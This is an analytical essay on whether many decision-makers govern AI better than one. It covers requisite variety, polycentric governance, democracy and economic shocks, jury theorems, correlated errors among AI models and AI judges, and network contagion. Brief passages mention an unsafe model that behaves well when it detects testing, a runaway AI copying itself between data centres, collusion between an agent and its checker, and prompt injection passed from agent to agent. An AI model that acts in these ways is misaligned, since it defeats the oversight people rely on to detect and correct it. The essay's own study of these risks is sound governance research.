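Above all, the theorem does not depend on who holds the responses. One agency with 64 options satisfies it as well as six companies with two options each. An advocate of many decision-makers therefore needs a further premise. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam supply one by arguing that, in a hierarchy, decisions involving the whole organisation cannot be more complex than the people at the top can manage. They give the failure of command economies as an example, since no committee could understand the allocation of a whole country's labour and resources, while markets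 allocate them without anyone having to understand the whole. The premise is convincing for human committees, but a very capable AI might raise the limit. Someone who wanted a single AI guardian, as Goertzel once did, could accept Ashby's law and hope that the guardian would have a wide enough range of responses by itself.

### Many small responses or a few large ones

Even if many independent decision-makers have more possible responses to a shock than one would, those responses may be too small. *From Big Data To Important Information* (2016) notes that Ashby's law treats all differences between disturbances as the same size. An army of ants can behave in an enormous variety of ways, but it cannot move a large object unless many ants push in the same direction.

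*A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) turns this into a stricter law. A system must have at least as much variety as its environment at every scale, where scale means how many parts act together. A surplus of small responses therefore cannot make up for a shortage of large ones. The paper also proves a sum rule: reorganising the parts does not change the system's variety summed over all scales, as long as the parts and their individual options stay the same.

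Twelve people who can each say yes or no make the trade-off easy to see:

| How they act | Possible patterns | Independent choices | People who move with each choice | Choices × people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 4,096 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| In three teams of four | 8 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| In lockstep | 2 | 1 | 12 | 12 |

Twelve people acting separately can adapt to twelve unrelated local problems, but each choice moves only one person. If they all act together, they can put all their effort into one action, but they have only two actions to choose from. If they work in teams, they can handle three medium-sized problems.

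AI could cause shocks of all these kinds. Criminals might use it to clone the voices of relatives in one town, forge invoices to a hospital in another and invent fake tenants in a third. Local banks, hospitals and housing offices know what is normal in their own work, so they can each respond differently and need little help from one another. A runaway AI system that copies itself between data centres would need a coordinated response. If the twelve people each managed one of the twelve data centres it could reach, all of them would have to cut it off, and cutting it off at only eleven might achieve nothing. An attack on the hospitals of one region would fall between these two cases and suit the teams.

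Carne Ross argues in *How Power Works* that AI already consists of innumerable interacting agents, that no fixed institution can control a system this complex, and that a central one might even help harm to spread. The multiscale law does not support such a sweeping conclusion. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam hold that the best type of hierarchy depends on the task. In healthcare, for instance, they assign vaccine delivery to large top-down organisations, because nearly everyone needs the same thing, and individual cases to local ones.

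The trade-off is also less severe than the table suggests, for three reasons.

People can act together without a commander. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam describe two unconnected thermostats that still switch on at the same time if both rooms get cold at once. Similarly, twelve data-centre managers who saw the same reliable warning could all disconnect a runaway AI system. But each would have to believe the warning and be willing to accept the consequences of acting on it, and a false alarm would shut down all twelve data centres at once.

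A group can also coordinate some choices and leave others free. The twelve managers might each have one choice about cutting off a runaway system and another about dealing with local fraud. If they made the first together and the second separately, they would have one large response and twelve small ones. The sizes of these responses add up to 24, the same as if the managers made every choice separately or every choice together, but this mixture suits both kinds of shock. A manager could no longer stay connected when the others disconnect, though society might prefer managers not to have that freedom.

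The sum stays constant only if the people and their options stay the same. A town that hires more engineers or gets better tools can have more variety at every scale. AI could supply such tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence that AI can make emergency forecasting, monitoring and response faster and more accurate. It also cites work in which AI agents found previously unknown software flaws, so that defenders could repair them early. Attackers can use the same abilities to create new disturbances. If AI doubles both the 64 disturbances and the 8 responses in Ashby's example, the minimum number of outcomes is still 8.

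### Drawing the boundaries in the right places

A society can have enough decision-makers at every scale and still connect them wrongly. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam imagine two pairs of friends who have to move two 200-pound couches. Each person can lift 100 pounds but can coordinate only with their own friend. They can move both couches if each pair takes one, but they can't move either if each couch gets one person from each pair, because the two people lifting it can't coordinate.

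Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam conclude from this that people should decide independent matters independently and connected matters together. Engineers call a system modular when its parts have many connections inside them and few between them. A modular society would let a town choose its own fraud checks, but it would make a bank, a telephone company and a cloud provider plan together if an attacker could use all three in one crime. These companies usually answer to different regulators, who are not organised to work together on such a shared problem. Dividing power among more regulators along the existing lines would not help.

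Modularity also limits the damage from a bad decision. When people at the top of a hierarchy make a mistake, it affects more of the system and takes longer to reverse. Boundaries between modules can slow the spread of a technical failure too, though connected networks have their own dangers.

The best-known institutional form of these ideas is polycentric governance, in which many decision-makers are formally independent but take account of one another and follow some shared rules. The American political economist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying it. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared police forces in American cities and found that small and medium-sized forces generally did everyday work such as patrolling at least as well as large ones, while specialised services such as crime laboratories benefited from size. This division of labour is close to the one the multiscale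 law implies.

Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) examined fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems whose users had made their own rules. Many groups had avoided ruining the resource for generations without a central government or private owners to manage it. The arrangements that lasted usually had clear boundaries, monitors who answered to the users, small penalties that increased with repeated offences, and cheap ways to settle disputes. In larger systems, local groups belonged to regional ones, which dealt with problems that no single group could solve.

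AI governance could copy some of this structure, with local bodies overseeing how hospitals and schools use AI and a wider body handling the few systems that could harm everyone. Some of the conditions are much harder to copy, because farmers on a canal can see which neighbour is taking too much water and will meet that neighbour again next year, while people cannot see what a distant laboratory is training. Starting with small penalties also works only if people can survive the first offence.

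Separate centres can also experiment. Suppose that any new method of stopping AI fraud has a 20% chance of working. A country that adopts one method everywhere has a 20% chance of success. If twelve cities try twelve different methods, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%. The cities whose methods failed can then adopt one that worked, though their residents lose money to fraud in the meantime.

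This advantage depends on how the cities are connected. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam note that cities which copy good policies and learn from each other's mistakes can reach decisions too complex for any one of them. But if they copy too eagerly, they all adopt the same policy before anyone knows whether it works, and if they hardly communicate, each has to find the answer by itself. Society must also be able to stop the experiments, as when a city drops a fraud filter that doesn't work. Releasing a model's weights openly is not such an experiment, because the laboratory cannot recall them.

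### Have democracies absorbed economic shocks better?

The closest large-scale test comes from economics. In the 1970s oil prices rose steeply, and many fast-growing developing countries stopped growing. In *Where Did All the Growth Go?*, Rodrik (1999) argued that politics was the main reason some countries collapsed while others recovered. A shock makes a country poorer, and somebody has to bear the loss. If social groups can agree on who bears it, the government can adjust its budget and exchange rate quickly. Otherwise, each group tries to push the loss onto the others, which delays the adjustment and makes the loss larger.

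An earlier lecture, *Globalization, Social Conflict and Economic Growth* (Rodrik, 1997), puts the idea in a formula:

change in growth = − external shocks × (latent social conflict ÷ institutions of conflict management)

Rodrik tested this on 92 countries. He measured shocks by changes in the terms of trade, meaning the prices a country gets for its exports relative to what it pays for imports. He used ethnic and linguistic division as a measure of latent conflict, and an index of democracy as a measure of institutions. He then gave each country a score by multiplying shocks by division and dividing by democracy. An increase of one standard deviation in the score, a typical difference between countries, was associated with growth 1.2 percentage points a year lower in 1975–89 than expected from the country's region and its growth in 1960–75. Over the whole period, that gap would leave average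 incomes about 15% lower. The result held when Rodrik excluded the richer countries or sub-Saharan Africa. When he used income inequality and the quality of government instead of ethnic division and democracy, the effect was smaller, at 0.7 points.

Rodrik (2000), in *Institutions for High-Quality Growth*, examined democracy separately because a combined score can't show how much of the effect comes from it. He compared 101 countries using an index of political rights and civil liberties during the 1970s. More democratic countries suffered smaller declines after their growth trend broke, with income, earlier growth, the size of the shocks, ethnic division and region held constant. The estimate was about three and a half times its margin of statistical error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

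Rodrik also found that growth fell further where the head of government was more independent of other institutions, both formally and in practice, and where ordinary people had less access to politics. This is evidence against the common belief, usually shared by opponents of distributed governance, that a crisis needs a strong leader with few constraints.

Three of the countries in Rodrik's lecture fit this pattern less neatly. South Korea, then under military rule, devalued its currency and tightened monetary policy in 1980, and its growth resumed after one bad year. Turkey's civilian government borrowed heavily and delayed the adjustment, which the country finally made with the help of a military regime and largely at the expense of farmers and workers. Brazil's inflation passed 100% under a military dictatorship and 1,000% after the return to civilian rule. The statistics describe a tendency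 across many countries, so a dictatorship can still respond quickly and a democracy can still respond badly.

The economist Raaj Sah argued in 1991 that democracies should be steadier in general, because when more people make decisions with imperfect information, their mistakes are more varied and partly cancel out. In Rodrik's data for 1960–89, moving from complete autocracy to complete democracy was associated with a fall of 1.3 percentage points in the standard deviation of annual economic growth, which measures how much growth varies from year to year. The fall was 2.3 points for consumption and 4.4 points for investment.

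Long-run growth showed a similar pattern. Average growth hardly depended on the type of government, but growth rates varied more among the 48 autocracies than among the 45 democracies, relative to their averages. The autocracies included both Singapore, which grew quickly, and Zaire, whose economy shrank. This variation is more relevant to AI than average growth is, because a society that fears a catastrophe should care most about avoiding the worst outcomes.

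These statistical patterns do not prove that democracy causes stability. Stable countries may find it easier to become democratic, or something else may cause both. Economists try to solve this problem with an instrument, a factor that affects democracy but could affect stability only through democracy. When Rodrik used secondary school enrolment as the instrument, the estimated effect of democracy on the volatility of growth doubled. But schooling could steady an economy directly, for instance by helping workers change jobs. The estimate would then include the effects of education as well as those of democracy.

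*Democracy, Volatility, and Economic Development* (Mobarak, 2005) estimated average growth and volatility together and used a different instrument for democracy, whether a country is Muslim. More democracy went with less volatility, and Mobarak called this link robust, unlike the disputed link between democracy and average growth. The instrument is open to a similar objection, because many Muslim countries export oil, whose price swings can make an economy unstable under any government. The analysis did include economic diversification, which had its own stabilising effect.

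Malik and Temple (2005), in *The Geography of Output Volatility*, offer a rival explanation for much of the difference in volatility between developing countries. Places far from large markets tend to export only a few kinds of goods, and their economies are more volatile. A remote democracy that exports only copper still suffers when the copper price falls. Geography and politics could both matter, but a comparison that leaves out geography may overstate the effect of politics. The findings of Rodrik and Mobarak are moderately good evidence that democracy helps countries through economic shocks, but the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

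### When people organise their own response

People often respond to a disaster before any government tells them to. They know which neighbours cannot walk and which roads are under water. In a chapter summarised in Pournaras and colleagues' introduction to the 2026 handbook on democracy and AI, Banerjee and colleagues discuss how self-organisation can outperform traditional crisis response. They think AI could spread what local people know, coordinate volunteers, and combine people's preferences more fairly than ordinary voting does. They also warn that a badly designed system can entrench bias, exclude people and put them under surveillance. For example, an app that learns from past requests where to send help might overlook a district where few people have smartphones.

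To show that self-organised groups usually do better, and not just that they can, researchers would have to compare many crises of similar severity, including those where volunteers got in the way. The chapter also proposes designing for inclusion, transparency and fair participation, so even a favourable result would apply to well-designed systems rather than to decentralisation in general.

Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, shows that independent decision-makers also need to be able to work together. City, state and federal authorities all had the power to act, but they coordinated only loosely, as *Fractal social organization as a foundation to pervasive social computing services* (2016) describes. The paper cites a RAND analysis which concluded that responders could have done more if the three levels of government had worked effectively with one another and with private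 helpers. New Orleans had several independent authorities and plenty of willing people, but lacked ways to combine local knowledge with the boats, buses and supplies that only larger organisations could provide.

### From oil prices to AI

Of the four risks in the transition, social disruption most resembles the shocks that Rodrik studied. If AI replaced a large share of office workers within a few years, a country would have to decide who bears the loss, as countries did when oil became expensive. Unemployed workers, the firms that save on wages and the taxpayers who fund benefits would disagree. In the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, South Korea and Thailand, by then more democratic, coped better than Indonesia. Rodrik credits democracy with three advantages in that crisis: voters could replace discredited leaders peacefully, governments had to bargain with the groups affected, and people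 with grievances had less reason to riot. All three would help a country to absorb mass unemployment caused by AI.

Independent decision-makers would help much less against a runaway AI system than against an economic shock. An economy can recover from a few years of bad policy, and the countries Rodrik studied had more than a decade to do so. A loss of control over AI might leave much less time, and perhaps no second attempt. Responding to it would also require the same action in many places, which is harder to achieve when each decides independently.

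The economic evidence is also much more about democracy than decentralisation. Every democracy in these samples had a national government, and nearly all of them could change taxes and spending across the whole country. A network of laboratories and institutes with no common authority would be very different. Rodrik's results on constrained leaders are the closest to evidence on the number of decision-makers, because parliaments and courts that can block a leader are additional centres of power. But being able to block a leader's response to a shock doesn't give an institution the means to respond itself. For example, giving five bodies a veto over the use of an emergency switch helps prevent its misuse but doesn't provide a second switch.

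Unlike an economic shock such as a rise in oil prices, a deliberate attack can also be aimed at the least prepared target. An attacker with a capable AI can test thousands of targets and strike the one that has no response. Variety among defenders helps if they have different weaknesses, because a method that defeats one will then fail against the next. It helps much less if they all rely on the same few AI models and so tend to make the same errors.

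## When many judges are more accurate than one

Before a society can respond to a shock, somebody has to work out what is happening. In the water example, the members of the network had to judge whether the new model could break into a treatment plant. Supporters of distributed governance expect a large group to get such questions right more often than one expert or agency would. Mathematicians have proved that it can, if its members are each right more than half the time and do not all make the same mistakes. AI models often make the same mistakes, so a network that relies on them may lose this advantage.

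### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the oldest version of the argument in 1785. Suppose three people vote on whether a model is dangerous, and each is right 60% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 21.6%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any one voter.

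For n voters who are each right with probability p, the chance of a correct majority is

P = Σ C(n,k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick the k voters who are right. The effect of group size is large in both directions:

| Voters | Correct majority if each is right 60% of the time | Correct majority if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
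| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

As *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out, the standard theorem covers an odd number of voters choosing between two options. The voters must be equally reliable, better than chance and independent, meaning that one voter's mistake gives no clue about whether another is mistaken. One option must also be objectively correct, which Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the main metaphysical assumption behind such results. The question of whether the model can shut down a water plant meets this condition. But the theorem gives no reason to trust a majority on whether a small town should bear more risk so that engineers elsewhere get a better tool, because that is mostly a question of values.

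The right-hand column of the table is worrying for unfamiliar AI risks. If an unsafe model behaves well whenever it detects a test, voters who rely on test results will mostly call it safe, and adding more such voters will make the wrong verdict almost certain.

Good average judgement doesn't remove this danger. Suppose 80% of questions are ordinary and each voter gets 70% of them right, while the other 20% are misleading and each voter gets only a fifth of them right. The average voter is then right 60% of the time. But the majority in a group of 101 gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it is right 80% of the time, and adding another 10,000 voters would not help. If each voter independently had a 60% chance of being right on every question, the majority of 101 would be right 98% of the time.

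The theorem requires voters to be both independent and competent, but Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in their 2016 working paper that these conditions are fundamentally in tension. In this example, the voters are competent across all the questions together, but they aren't independent because they fail together on the misleading ones. Within the misleading questions alone, they are independent but no longer competent.

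A close vote also deserves much less trust than the size of the group suggests. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that a majority with a lead of d votes is right as 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ), where p is each voter's chance of being right. If 101 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time split 51 to 50, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as a single voter. If they split 56 to 45, the majority is right 99% of the time. A network that publishes only the winner of a vote therefore leaves out the margin, which is the best evidence of how far to trust the result.

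### Do diverse groups beat the best individuals?

Some decisions about AI require people to search for a solution rather than vote, as when engineers need to repair a flaw in a model's safeguards. Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in a 2004 paper that a diverse group can find better solutions than a group of the best individual problem solvers.

Their simulation placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value. Each searcher had three step lengths, such as 2, 5 and 11, and moved whenever one of these steps led to a higher value. When no step helped, the next searcher in the group took over from that point. A group of ten searchers picked at random reached higher values on average than a group of the ten that did best alone. The top ten tended to use similar steps, so where one got stuck, the others often did too.

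Hong and Page also proved that a large enough random group will beat an equally large group of top performers chosen from a sufficiently large pool. The theorem assumes that no searcher always finds the best point, that all of them recognise a better point when they reach it, and that wherever one gets stuck, someone else in the pool can make progress.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that this is trivial because the assumptions almost guarantee that a big random group finds the best solution. Choosing the best performers from a huge pool, by contrast, produces copies of a single searcher who sometimes gets stuck. She also argued that the simulation showed the value of randomness in a search procedure, which computer scientists already knew about, and didn't show anything about diversity among people. The philosopher Daniel Singer defended the diversity interpretation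 in 2019. That year, Patrick Grim and colleagues changed the simulation so that nearby points had more similar values, and found that the result depended on how random the values were. When skill on one problem carries over to the next, choosing the best performers makes more sense.

Thompson's criticism refutes the claim that diversity beats ability, but ten experts with the same training may still do little better than one of them. The result also assumes that everyone recognises a better answer, which limits how it applies to AI. Someone who finds a working attack on a water plant can demonstrate it to the others, but nobody can demonstrate in the same way that no attack exists. Diverse searchers should therefore help a network more with finding dangers than with certifying that a model is safe.

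### Counting the effective number of judges

Suppose that each of n judges estimates a risk, and that each estimate has an error with variance σ². If the errors are independent, their average has variance σ²/n. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The group is then only as reliable as a smaller number of independent judges:

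effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 judges and ρ = 0.3, the effective number of judges is 100/30.7, or about three. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

| Correlation ρ | 10 judges count as | 100 judges count as | Unlimited judges count as | Correct majority of 100, each right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | unlimited | 98% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 | 73% |
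| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 64% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 60% |

The last column uses an approximation from *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). The approximation is rough when the effective number is small. Even a correlation of 0.1 removes most of the gain predicted by Condorcet's theorem.

### How alike are the mistakes of AI models?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions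 that both got wrong, so using one as a second opinion on the other would almost never have exposed those errors. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

Similar models are also poor overseers of each other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine AI judges marked the answers of 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model but only 67% from one of Meta's Llama models, which had scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test. In a separate comparison of 130 models, mistakes became more alike as capability rose, even between models from different developers. If that continues, AI overseers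 will share more blind spots with the systems they check just as people come to depend more on AI oversight.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings. By the same formula, the human annotators had an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8 on three datasets. This comparison favours the humans, because their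 own majority defines the correct answer, so most of them can never be wrong on the same question.

The average correlation between judges' errors can hide how often every judge is wrong at once, which is the most dangerous case. Suppose three models judge four questions. All three fail on the first question, and a different one fails alone on each of the others. Each model fails half the time, and the failures of any two are uncorrelated. But all three fail together on a quarter of the questions, twice as often as three fully independent models would.

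In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found a similar excess among 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, about two and a half times as often as expected from their average correlation. No voting rule can select the right answer to a problem that every model gets wrong. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Chen also found that combining models rarely did better than using the best one.

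Voting can fail even when a member of the group has the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Hong and Page's searchers would have benefited from a single correct member because they recognise a better answer when they see it, whereas a vote only counts how many members give each answer.

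Buying models from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found error correlations of about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme values. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than the rest. The correlations in these studies vary too widely with the task for a governance network to simply adopt one of the figures, but they make independence a poor default assumption.

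### A network that consults the same few models

Suppose that 100 members all consult one AI, which is as accurate as each of them. Each member copies its answer on a randomly chosen share s of decisions and otherwise decides alone. The correlation between two members' errors, ρ, is s². If members copy the AI on 55% of decisions, ρ is about 0.3 and the 100 members count as about three independent members. If they copy it on 20%, they count as about 20. Their errors can be correlated in this way even if they never speak to one another and each thinks their own vote is independent.

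AI advice could make every member of a group more accurate but the majority vote less accurate. Suppose 101 independent people, each right 60% of the time, all start following an AI that is right 90% of the time. The majority's accuracy would fall from 98% to 90%. Following the AI would still help if the people had not been independent to begin with. The group that failed on every misleading question was right only 80% of the time, so following the AI would raise its accuracy by ten percentage points.

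Using several AIs does not help much if one of them dominates. If 60 of 100 members always follow one model, that model's answer decides every vote. An attacker who learns to fool it controls the result, and the 60 to 40 vote still looks like a comfortable majority. The same problem affects AI delegates that vote on people's behalf.

A network can recover some independence. Members could record their own judgement before consulting an AI and disclose which model they used. The network could also give votes to model families instead of individual models. *Hidden Clones* (2026) argues that this helps when one family is much larger than the others, as long as each family is usually right.

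The judges can also be one model given different information. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one AI model in three ways to classify speakers at city council meetings, with different examples or excerpts each time. The three versions were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority was right 87.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time, so varying the information achieved only a small part of the possible gain.

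### When people influence one another

Members of a real network talk to each other, which makes their opinions more alike but not necessarily less accurate. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) asked people to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal. They assigned participants at random to a decentralised network, a centralised network with one highly connected person, or a control group. Only people in the networks saw other people's answers before revising their own. Seeing those answers improved the group's estimate in the decentralised networks and worsened it in the centralised ones.

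For example, suppose three people guess that a 500-calorie meal has 480, 360 and 300 calories, an average of 380. People whose guesses are more accurate tend to be more confident and revise less. If the first person stands firm and the other two move halfway towards the average of the guesses they see, the new guesses are 480, 375 and 360, and the average rises to 405. Now suppose the network is centralised around the person who guessed 300, who stands firm while the others see only that guess. They move halfway to 300, and the average falls to 340. If the person who guessed 480 had been at the centre instead, the average would have risen to 430. The effect of a centralised network therefore depends on how accurate the central person is.

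Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. But Almaatouq (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, argues that network shape alone does not determine how accurate a crowd is. A reanalysis of four experiments with 4,002 participants found that the effect of network shape also depended on how the first guesses were distributed. The participants had no reason to mislead each other, unlike companies that want permission to release a model.

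### Teams of AI agents

AI agents are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with several kinds of team on six sets of tasks. In one kind, three agents worked separately. In another, a coordinator directed three agents and checked their work. In a third, three agents debated as equals. Every arrangement had the same total computing budget. The success rates on five of the sets were as follows, with some figures calculated from reported percentage changes:

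| Task | One agent | Separate agents | Coordinator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

Teams did well on financial analysis because agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. They did badly on planning, where each step depended on the one before and messages between agents used up the budget. Neither the coordinator nor the debate was better on every task. In all five sets, agents that worked separately did worse than both kinds of team that communicated.

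The study reports that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for debating agents and 4.4 times for those with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the number of wrong answers. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. The system also joined the separate agents' outputs without comparing them or holding a vote, so the experiment did not test Condorcet's theorem.

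When Kim, Gu and colleagues repeated the web research with GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3.0 models, separate agents still did worse than a single one with GPT-5.2, at 35% against 45%, but slightly better with both Gemini models. The best team for each model used either a coordinator or a debate, and reached 48% to 50%. Across the main experiments, teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. Today's stronger models pass that level on many more tasks, so they may gain less from teamwork.

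These results are less relevant to governance because three agents had to share the computing power that one agent could use alone. Each laboratory or public institute in a network would bring its own computing power, so several members could check the same model separately and then compare their findings, as long as the decision was not urgent.

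## How failures spread through a connected network

Members of a network need connections to compare findings, send warnings and lend one another staff, but the same connections can carry losses, faulty software and false messages. Economists have studied this trade-off closely in banking, where loans between banks can spread a loss thinly or cause one bank after another to fail.

### When links absorb a loss and when they pass it on

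Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) showed in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* that dense lending between banks makes a financial system safer when losses are small and less safe when they are large. Economists had previously disagreed about whether such lending made the system safer.

In their model, each of n banks normally earns a and owes v to outsiders such as depositors, whom it must pay before it pays other banks. The difference, a − v, is its cushion. The banks also owe one another large sums. If one bank suffers a loss bigger than its cushion, it cannot repay its fellow banks in full, and some of them may then be unable to pay their own debts. The critical size of the first loss is

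ε* = n(a − v)

which is the sum of all the cushions in the network.

If ten banks each have a cushion of 1, the critical loss is 10. The figures below, calculated from the model, show what happens when one bank loses 8 or 12.

| Who lends to whom | Loss of 8: banks that fail | Loss of 8: cost to depositors | Loss of 12: banks that fail | Loss of 12: cost to depositors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every bank to every other | 1 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
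| Each bank to one neighbour, in a ring | 7 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Two separate groups of five | 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

In this example, ten banks can each absorb a loss of 1, and one of them loses 8. If every bank lends to every other, the first bank absorbs 1 and passes on 7, so the other nine lose about 0.8 each, which they can absorb. If the banks lend in a ring, the next bank takes the whole 7 and passes on 6, and the failures stop only at the eighth bank. A loss of 12 is more than the ten banks can absorb together, and all of them fail in both arrangements.

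After the smaller loss, two separate groups do worse than the fully linked network, because the five healthy banks in the other group cannot help absorb it. After the larger loss, the separate groups do best, because those five banks survive. But separation leaves more of the loss with depositors at the first bank, who lose 7 instead of 2.

Several small shocks can do as much damage as a large one. If p banks are hit at once, the critical loss for each is n(a − v)/p. In the fully linked network, a loss of 6 at one bank would cause a single failure, but losses of 6 at two banks would cause all ten to fail.

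Acemoglu and colleagues also found that the usual measures of importance in a network can misidentify the bank whose failure is most dangerous. They instead measure each bank's distance from the failed bank. This distance equals the average number of steps it takes to reach the failed bank by moving at random from each bank to one that owes it money, with larger debts more likely to be chosen. If the initial loss is large enough, every bank within a certain distance also fails.

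Some burdens on a network of people and AIs behave like these losses. If ten water companies each have one spare engineer, together they can handle an attack that needs eight engineers, but an attack that needs twelve could leave every company short of staff and still continue.

Dense links don't dilute harms that computers can copy, however small those harms are at first. A loss of 7 shared among nine banks is small for each, but a faulty update sent to nine water plants is equally faulty in every one. The same links let members copy a repair or a warning just as easily, so the outcome depends on whether the harm or the response spreads faster.

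### May's stability condition

A second model concerns disturbances that grow as members react to one another. In 1970 Ashby, whose law of requisite variety underlies the argument for many decision-makers, and Mark Gardner ran computer experiments on randomly connected systems. As they added links, the systems changed abruptly from stable to unstable. Two years later Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, gave a formula for where this happens. A large random system is almost certainly stable if

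σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is above 1. S is the number of members, which for May were species. C is the share of possible links that exist, and σ is the typical strength of a link compared with the speed at which a member returns to normal by itself. "Stable" means that a small disturbance dies out.

The product SC is roughly the number of links per member. In a network of 50 institutions with 10% of the possible links and a typical strength of 0.4, the left side is 0.4 × √5, or 0.89. This is below 1, so small disturbances fade. If the network grows to 100 institutions with everything else unchanged, the left side rises to 1.26 and small disturbances grow. The members could restore stability by keeping fewer than 6.25% of the possible links, by reacting less strongly to one another, or by correcting their own mistakes about 30% faster.

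May's assumption of random links limits where this result applies, and a network that passes his test could still be unstable. In his model, a link is as likely to push a member one way as the other, so many effects cancel out. AI agents that trust and copy one another mostly push in the same direction. Suppose that each of 100 agents has ten links of strength 0.15. If the directions are random, the left side of May's formula is 0.47, well within the stable range. If all the links reinforce errors, their strengths add up to 1.5, and each error causes more than one new error before anyone corrects it.

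Other patterns make a network more stable than May's formula suggests. In 2012 the ecologists Stefano Allesina and Si Tang studied systems in which one member of each linked pair gains from the other's loss, as predators do from their prey. In their standard case, the stability limit rose from 1 to about 2.75. An AI that checks another's work can have a similar effect, because more mistakes prompt more correction, but only if the checker notices them.

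### Software, models and messages

In an AI network, shared software can spread a fault to everyone who uses it in one step. If a hundred laboratories have no contact with one another but all install programs from the same online store, a corrupted program could affect all of them at once. The store is one step away from every laboratory, so by that measure it might be the most dangerous member of the network, even though it has no vote. A shared model can also lead everyone who relies on it to make correlated errors.

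Errors can spread in steps through messages between agents, as in May's model. If 20 agents each handle one stage of a task and each is right 98% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 67% of the time unless somebody catches the mistakes. Prompt injection can also spread between agents. An agent that reads a planted instruction on a web page may include it in a summary for a second agent, which has less reason to reject it because it now comes from another agent.

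*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of such groups by the agents' goals. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two agents respond to the same water shortage by drawing on the same reservoir. Conflict happens when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. For example, the agents of two towns might compete for the last spare pumps, each faithfully serving its own town. Collusion is cooperation that people did not want, such as between an agent and the one supposed to check it.

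They also list conditions that make these failures more likely, including feedback loops, errors that spread from agent to agent, and cascading security failures. They point out that developers mostly test AI systems one at a time. Such tests could show that each town's agent is obedient and competent without showing what the two will do when they interact.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) consider the more drastic possibility that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. One agent could find documents, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, while a fourth assigned the work. If enough agents with different skills joined in, the group might become able to do almost anything a person can, and people might not notice when it did.

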